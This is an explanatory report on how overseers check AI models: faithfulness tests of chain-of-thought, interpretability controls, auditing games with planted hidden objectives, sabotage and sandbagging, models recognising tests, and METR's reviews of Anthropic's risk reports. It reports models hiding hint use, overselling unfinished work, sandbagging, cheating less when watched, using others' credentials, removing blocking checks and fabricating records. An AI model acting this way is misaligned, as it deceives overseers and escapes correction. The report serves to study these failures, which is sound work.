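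Acknowledgment rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young offers three likely reasons: the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the studies used different criteria for acknowledgment. Young also scored the same answers in two ways. One method counted phrases such as "the professor believes" as acknowledgment, and used a panel of language models only if it found none. The other had a language model judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For hints that appealed to an expert, the first method gave 97.3% and the second 53.9%. Models apparently often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the result of their own analysis.

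Models acknowledged 35.5% of the hints that referred to their own supposed earlier answer, but 79.4% of those that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. An overseer who sees only the final answer learns much less. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

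Models' explanations can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say that one river is longer than another, then say the opposite when the rivers' order in the question is reversed, and give plausible reasons both times. Models that reason at length did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

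Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests depend on a weakness that disappears as models improve. If a model ignores wrong hints, there are no changed answers to examine. But hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers in Young's models, and recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still follow some wrong hints. Newer models also don't always have more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, and stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading it.

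### Write-ups that persuade the reviewer

Models' accounts of their finished work can also mislead. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that the models he used, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold their work and played down problems on large tasks that were hard to check.

In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its report. Reports on unfinished work tended to list at length what the model had done, sometimes with check marks. Yet when he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

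Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work. When he told a reviewer not to trust existing descriptions, the reviewer gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. In harder ones, the write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the model had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs in which the model cheated could look better while accomplishing less, so the reviewers' scores were sometimes a poor guide to progress.

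These are one researcher's observations, without counts or a comparison group. He says he gives models unusually difficult tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods, which probably makes such problems more common and more visible. He thought it about 70% likely that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on similarly difficult tasks. He expected them to last longer on work whose quality human experts often disagree about, which is also where an owner most needs a reviewer.

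An organisation could measure how much its reviewers depend on the write-up by showing them the same piece of work with an accurate description, with an inflated one and with no description. If the inflated description raises their scores, they are partly grading the description. This applies to human reviewers as much as to AI ones.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from the model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model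 that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the model's internal activity at each step of the reasoning into words, then trains a classifier on those words to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

Such methods may find information that the text leaves out, but they can also find patterns that have nothing to do with how the model works. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem with brain scans. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional scenes, because the researchers had left out a correction for the number of comparisons.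 If an analysis checks 10,000 places and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, it will find about 500 active places by chance alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random ones. When the random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some success. Even a random network passes on traces of the words it receives, so a probe can learn by itself that some words are more common in bad reviews. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present in a model's activity, but not that the model uses it.

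As a control, researchers apply the same explanation method to the trained network and to a copy with random weights. If the explanations look equally good, their quality isn't evidence about what the model has learned.

In an early use of this control, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps in 2018. These maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. Some still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. A map that traces the outline of a bird may convince people simply because the picture contains a bird.

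#### Sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models (most of which are transformers, a type of neural network). At any point in its computation, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, and each number may be involved in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent this list as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as legal language or sarcasm.

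There are too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of what they have in common. It then reads passages with some words marked, and must use the description to pick out the passages where the marked words activate the feature. The better it does, the more interpretable the feature supposedly is.

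Heap and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only in a further control that replaced the usual representation of each word with random noise. The difference between trained and random networks was smaller in larger models.

A different measurement did distinguish trained models from random networks. Features in the later stages of a trained model's computation tended to respond to a wider variety of words, while features in random networks stayed closer to single words. A feature that responds only to the word "serendipitous" is very easy to describe, so its explanation can score well without revealing anything the model has learned.

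#### What defenders can reply

Heap and colleagues criticise the average score, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless. They accept that features from trained models were more complex and abstract, and they report earlier results that favour the tool. Sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones, and in very small language models the scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Another defence is that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, and a sparse autoencoder may correctly describe that computation. The tool would then not be inventing features, but an overseer would still need to know which ones came from training.

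*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers some more general replies. One is that these faults belong to particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper answers that many of the proposed fixes are themselves statistical controls, so researchers might as well use controls routinely. Another reply is that engineers should judge an explanation by whether it helps them do something. The paper accepts this point but notes that a test of usefulness can also produce a dead salmon if nobody compares the result with a control.

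Comparing a trained network with randomised copies is easy, so researchers have little excuse for omitting this control. Suppose a method gives the trained network a higher score than any of 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places, so it would come first with probability 1/21, or about 4.8%. Researchers can also compare the trained network with a partly trained one, or shuffle the labels they are trying to predict.

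However, an explanation can pass this control and still be wrong, because passing shows only that the explanation is related to what the model learned. The control matters less in exploratory work, such as searching for a planted flaw, where an explanation is useful if it suggests where to look next.

### Predicting the model's behaviour in new cases

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in cases they haven't seen. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained their answers. Five language models then each tried to predict the model's answer to a similar question that differed in at most two details. They predicted once after seeing only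 the original question and answer, and once after also seeing the explanation.

The prediction without the explanation is the baseline. It is essential because a predictor can often be right just by assuming that the model will give the same answer again. Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the remaining room for improvement the explanation fills:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

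A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictors overall. All 18 models had positive gains, ranging from 11% to 37%.

But any sensible explanation might help, even one written by someone who knew nothing about the model's workings. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced some explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The table applies their average gains for three GPT-5 models to 1,000 cases, with an invented baseline of 700 correct predictions.

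| What the predictor sees besides the question and answer | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 0 |
| An unrelated model's explanation | 795 | 31.7% |
| The model's own explanation | 808 | 35.9% |

The model's own explanation leads to 108 more correct predictions than the baseline, while an outsider's guess at the model's reasons leads to 95 more. Only the remaining 13 are evidence that the model reported something about itself that an outsider could not supply. This advantage was small but consistent, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five model families, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

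Some explanations were worse than none. GPT-5.2 was given a scenario in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. It chose to drive straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on again. Someone who assumed it would spare the women would have predicted both choices correctly.

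For GPT-5.2, all five predictors were wrong in 7.7% of cases after reading the explanation, compared with about 15% for the worst small model. Explanations helped much less with moral dilemmas (an average gain of 6%) than with diagnosing diabetes (43%). An overseer who knew only the overall average would trust explanations too much on moral dilemmas.

#### People gain less than programs

Mayne and colleagues' predictors were language models, but human overseers also need to learn from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

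That is a gain of 0.02 / 0.386, or about 5%, by Mayne and colleagues' formula. It amounts to roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much larger and resembles the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil described.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped some people by stating a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Others relied on a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant used that comparison to predict, wrongly, what the model would say about police officers.

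The two language models that Hong and Roth used as predictors gained far more from explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. When a language model and the human participants predicted the same cases, they agreed only about 60% of the time. So showing that an explanation helps another model doesn't establish that it will help people.

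How much explanations help also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but had much more room for improvement when the model made medical suggestions. They think the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. To predict a medical suggestion, a person may need to know which medical claims the model treats as true, and its explanation of one case won't list them all.

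An overseer also cannot identify the useful explanations by how plausible they sound. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an earlier study, found no correlation between an explanation's plausibility and how well it let people predict a model's answers. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

#### Setting the test in the warehouse

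The warehouse owner could test the manager's comprehension the same way. The owner runs the software on a copy of the stock records in 40 situations that the weekly report doesn't cover, and asks the manager to predict each decision. Suppose the simple rule "it will do what it did last week" gets 32 right and the manager gets 34. The manager makes six errors instead of the rule's eight, a 25% improvement, but that difference is only two cases. The owner would learn more by including many situations where the software's decision differs from last week's, since the simple rule fails there.

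The owner doesn't need to know which decision is right to use the test, only which one the software made. The test therefore still works on problems that are too hard for the owner, whereas training the reporter in the vault example required people to know the correct answers. But it can't show whether the software's decisions are good, and it reveals little about rare situations that nobody thought to include.

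### Predicting what a change to the model will do

An explanation of a model's internals should also predict what happens when someone alters them. Checking these predictions tests the third part of comprehension, foreseeing the effects of a change. This test is harder to pass with an explanation that only fits past behaviour.

Suppose a small model adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that one of its components stores the sum of the first two. The model calculates 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and, in a separate run, 5 + 1 + 7 = 13. The researcher then repeats the first run but replaces the component's activity with its activity from the second. Each explanation predicts a different result:

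| What the component does | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Stores the sum of the first two numbers | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Stores only the first number | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 |

An output of 10 is good evidence for the researcher's claim. Switching the component off would have been less informative, because the first two explanations both predict a wrong answer in that case. The test would also have been less informative if the second run had been 1 + 4 + 7. The first two numbers would again have added up to 5, so the claim would have predicted an output of 9, the same as if the component did nothing.

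In an interchange intervention, researchers replace some of a network's internal activations on one input with those from another, then check whether the explanation predicts the resulting output. They repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report the share of outputs predicted correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the method as better at distinguishing explanations than removing parts of a network, but warns that a high score doesn't prove an explanation correct.

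Redundancy complicates these tests. A network may calculate the same thing in several places, so that when researchers disable one, another compensates. If a second component also stored the sum, the output in the example might stay at 9 even though the researcher was right about the first component. A failed prediction therefore doesn't always refute the claim, but it does show that the researcher couldn't foresee the change's effect, which is what matters to someone who wants to correct the model.

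A search that is too flexible can also produce high scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which part of a model's activity stands for "the sum", so they look for a part that fits. If the search allows complicated enough combinations, it can find a good fit in a network that doesn't do the calculation. Some methods of this type have produced explanations for random networks. Several incompatible explanations can also score well on the same network. Researchers can reduce these risks by restricting the search, testing on new pairs of inputs and reporting how well rival explanations scored on the same interventions.

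Finally, an explanation can pass these tests and still be of no use to a person. Studies suggest that people can simulate only a handful of interacting parts in their heads. A diagram with 5,000 components might predict every intervention correctly when a computer works through it, yet not help the warehouse owner understand the software. To find out whether the manager understands it, the owner has to have the manager use the explanation to predict, in writing, what a change will do before anyone makes it.

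## Auditing exercises on models with a known hidden flaw

Overseers cannot test an explanation of a flaw that nobody has noticed, because nobody has written one. Some developers therefore carry out an alignment audit before releasing a model, which is an open-ended search for unintended behaviour such as flattery, sabotage or a hidden goal. If the auditors find nothing, the model may be sound, or the auditors may be unable to find its flaws.

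In an auditing exercise, organisers train a flaw into a model, investigators who don't know what it is search for it, and the organisers check the investigators' answer. This is like testing a human reviewer with planted errors, except that the error is in the model itself. Repeating the exercise with many flaws gives a success rate, which shows how far a clean report from the same method can be trusted.

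### A model with a secret objective

The best-known exercise comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The organisers gave a language model the objective of exploiting biases in reward models and trained it not to admit this. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement, and they can have biases that people don't share.

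Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure and repeat it on another model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Then, as in the original experiment, they rewarded answers that exploited all but five of the biases. Finally, they trained the model to conceal its objective. The finished model also exploited the five held-out biases, so it had learned something more general than the specific biases it was rewarded for exploiting.

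The model's answers were slightly odd. It mentioned that July has 31.0 days and recommended documentaries after explaining photosynthesis. A careful reader could spot these habits but would still have to work out that they had a common cause.

Four human teams investigated the original model, and three found the objective. If they were a random sample of auditors, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). Four results also can't separate the effect of a team's tools from the effect of its skill. A team that has learned the answer can't try again.

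Organisers can rerun an AI auditor from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that solved the same exercise in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this exercise to develop the agent, so both figures may be too high.

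Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to the agent's success. The search would be especially useful here because the training data included documents that explicitly described the biases. There may be no such documents for a flaw that arises by accident.

Querying the original model in unusual ways also gave some clues. When Marks and colleagues had it write a user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, and when they had it continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. Even at 1.2%, someone who drew 100 samples would have had about a 70% chance of seeing at least one clue. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero, although the flaw was almost the same. A sparse autoencoder did reveal a feature that was active both when the replica exploited a bias and when it processed the documents about the biases. But the researchers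 already knew what to look for, and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

### What auditors can do with more access

These results bear on an earlier argument about how much auditors need to see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main kinds of access:

- Black-box: auditors can send inputs and read the outputs.
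- White-box: they can also inspect the weights and internal activity, and train the model further.
- Outside-the-box: they can see the training data, source code, documentation or the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading its source code. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, trace them to internal processes, and use further training to check for dormant abilities. A secure interface could run these analyses without releasing the weights, so auditors wouldn't be able to copy the model.

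*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing models by querying them. It treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that such audits are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than audits with stronger access. It also claims that their results reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test. Otherwise the two papers are compatible, since Casper and colleagues don't want auditors to stop asking questions. The remaining question is how much each further kind of access adds, and an exercise can measure that by giving the same investigator different tools.

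### Success rates by tool

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran auditing exercises on 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, into four models in different ways. The investigator was an agent built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

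| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many user messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes many openings for the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
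| Records of conversations run by another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make answers more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only queries. This seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, but the table compares particular tools used by one fairly weak agent, and none of them gave it the training data, which had mattered so much in the earlier exercise. The successful black-box techniques also require more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window offers, so an outsider with "black-box access" might not be able to use them.

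White-box tools did help in some cases. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one model with planted scepticism about laws that regulate AI, the agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Three other tools did even better on that model, and two of them were black-box.

Some tools produced the right evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. One planted behaviour was writing code that passed specific tests without solving the underlying problem. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other runs, misleading tools led the agent away from questions that would have worked. For example, when the researchers adjusted models to be more honest, the models often reported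 faults they didn't have. An auditor with full access to a model may therefore learn less than one who only asks it questions.

How the organisers trained the flaw into the model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anyone who tested a tool only on the easiest type would have trusted it too much.

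Every AuditBench model had a planted flaw, and the agent could guess ten times without penalty. The success rates therefore don't show how often the same method would report a flaw in a model without one.

### Exercises that include sound models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and included two versions without this flaw. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and tasks for each audit. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

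He classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

The agent's own summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always flagged it in its notes on individual transcripts, but left this evidence out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A manager who relied on the summary would have approved the other two saboteurs.

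The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the test easier. But the two sound models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs were harder to pick out.

Investigators did much worse in an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test. A team received five models, two of which sandbagged. After 160 person-hours with queries and some white-box tools, the team classified only one model correctly. It identified one of the sandbagging models but missed the other, and it wrongly flagged all three normal models.

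In a second phase, the team could also train the models, and it caught the sandbagger it had missed earlier. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. The team still got only two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues stress that one team and a handful of models can't give a reliable error rate. The training may still be useful to a developer who mainly wants to measure a model's full ability, because it can remove sandbagging even when the developer can't tell whether there was any.

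### Models that recognise a test

Auditors infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves during an audit. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make this inference unreliable if the model then behaves differently.

The simplest way to measure how well models recognize tests is to ask them about examples. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked questions such as whether anybody would be harmed if the answer were subtly wrong. They used the models' answers to score how much each record looked like a test. The main result is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.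 It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models, and was higher for the newest model from each of three commercial developers than for its predecessors.

A model may recognise a test when asked but never consider the possibility otherwise. Asking also assumes that the model answers honestly. Researchers can instead look for spontaneous remarks in the chain of thought, but these miss any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. Probes of internal activity avoid that problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, although, as with any probe, this doesn't show that the models used the information.

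For Anthropic's latest measure, an investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model both internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The investigator concluded that this had happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

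The direction of the effect seems to vary. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that invited cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

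OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports the opposite pattern. Coding agents respected warnings less often in a test of that behavior than in similar cases from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

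The models' success rate depended heavily on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore a warning. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models but gave a poor estimate of how often any of them would ignore a warning. The real cases also matched the test only approximately.

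Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it were separate abilities. A high awareness score therefore doesn't prove that an audit failed, but it leaves the auditor unsure whether the model would still behave well in use. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment for this reason.

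More realistic tests may reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that when researchers built tests from real conversations, models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in actual use. OpenAI warns that small inconsistencies in a simulated tool's replies can still reveal a test, and that a setting which convinced one generation of models may not convince the next. Another approach requires white-box access, because auditors can't adjust a model's internal activity through queries alone. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

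Even these remedies depend on knowing when a model recognises a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A success rate on planted flaws is useful only if natural flaws are about as hard to find, and there is reason to expect them to be harder. Organisers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of training on one narrow topic, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves easily read traces in a small part of the model's internal activity. A natural flaw may develop gradually and be more spread out. Investigators in an exercise also generally know there is a flaw, so they keep looking, whereas a real auditor may give up on a model that seems fine.

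Natural flaws could also be easier to detect than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their organisers deliberately built models to defeat the investigators, while nobody designs an accidental flaw to escape detection. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might also reveal them in its chain of thought. But it might adapt to the investigators' methods, which the models built to sandbag in the exercise could not do.

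How often an auditor finds a flaw also depends on the type of flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in models that dealt with clinical questions. It found racial bias most often, then gender bias, and age bias least often, so a detection rate measured on racial bias would have overstated its success on age bias. When the auditor could only query the models, it did better on those whose chain of thought mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79).

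One reply is to plant many kinds of flaw in many ways and report the whole range of results, as AuditBench does. Nobody knows which of its models best resemble future flawed systems, so a cautious developer would plan for the 22% as well as the 51%. Another reply is that auditors also find flaws that nobody planted. OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones. These discoveries show that auditing can find some real flaws, but the share it finds is unknown because nobody has a list of the ones it missed.

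The objection also applies less to failed audits than to successful ones. An audit that misses a blatant planted saboteur is unlikely to catch a subtle one that arose naturally, so finding the planted one is only a minimum requirement.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that an audit method finds 70% of planted flaws and never accuses a sound model. Before the audit, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be flawed and 800 sound. The audit would catch 140 of the flawed ones and pass the other 60, along with all 800 sound ones. The probability that a model with a clean report is flawed is therefore

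60 / (60 + 800) ≈ 7%

A clean report is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely for a sound model as for a flawed one. That is worthwhile evidence, but it isn't enough if the model was likely to be flawed to begin with. If the developer put the probability of a flaw at 50% before the audit, it would still be 23% after a clean report, compared with about 1.6% if they had started at 5%.

The result also depends on the assumptions about the audit:

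| Starting from a 20% chance of a flaw | Flawed models that pass, out of 200 | Sound models that pass, out of 800 | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit finds 70% of flaws | 60 | 800 | 7.0% |
| It also accuses 20% of sound models | 60 | 640 | 8.6% |
| Half the flawed models recognise the audit and behave well | 130 | 800 | 14.0% |
| A second, independent audit also finds nothing | 18 | 800 | 2.2% |
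| A second audit with the same blind spots also finds nothing | 60 | 800 | 7.0% |

In the second row, the false alarms barely change the value of a clean report, but they make a report of a flaw much less reliable. The audit would flag 140 flawed models and 160 sound ones, so a flagged model would be slightly more likely to be sound than flawed. The developer would have to investigate further before drawing a conclusion.

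The 70% is uncertain because it comes from only ten trials. One of Anthropic's automated agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, found 7 out of 10 planted behaviours, with a person reviewing the transcripts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw would be 14% at the lowest of those rates and 2% at the highest. Planting another 90 flaws would narrow the range considerably, but it would not show whether natural flaws are equally easy to find.

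Whether 7% is low enough depends on the flaw and on what the developer plans to do with the model. It would be tolerable for a habit of adding needless decimal places, but if the flaw were a tendency to sabotage safety research, about one in 14 models with a clean report would have it.

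## What outside inspectors of AI developers have been able to see

Developers run most alignment audits themselves, so outsiders who read that a model has passed are relying on the developer's account. Since 2025, a few developers have let outsiders examine what that account is based on. Most of these inspections have involved METR, a nonprofit that is funded by donations and takes no fee from the companies, although they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

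### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the review, METR read the unredacted report, an internal review of it by another Anthropic team, and samples of data from the alignment tests. Nearly all of this evidence came from Anthropic.

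METR therefore wrote down the assumptions its judgement depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the models' chains of thought to look acceptable. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and whoever reads its reasoning learns less. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

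An inspector who only collected the answers would have missed this error. METR could ask a good question, but it could not search Anthropic's records for the answer, so Anthropic's staff had to find the error there.

It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted an answer, one interview would have a 20% chance of reaching such a person, and ten would have about an 89% chance.

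In March 2026 METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined the same argument for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and again agreed that the risk was very low, but this time it was uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised the tests as artificial, and it had misbehaved in some ways that the tests had missed. METR's confidence in its overall conclusion depended partly on evidence from outside Anthropic, namely weeks of public use without a major incident.

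METR also criticised a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which was the company's main evidence that the model's abilities were still limited. At first, three of them said it was likely that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said this was already possible. Anthropic went back to only those five, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it. All five changed their minds, which brought the final count to zero. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR suspected that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

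Anthropic's automated monitoring of Claude Code covered 10% of use, and METR recommended moving closer to 100%. If the monitored sessions are a random sample and a model misbehaves in one session, there is a 10% chance that session is monitored. If it misbehaves in 20 sessions, the chance that at least one is monitored is about 88%. Low coverage is therefore a bigger problem for rare, serious acts than for repeated misbehavior.

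Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but METR also thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

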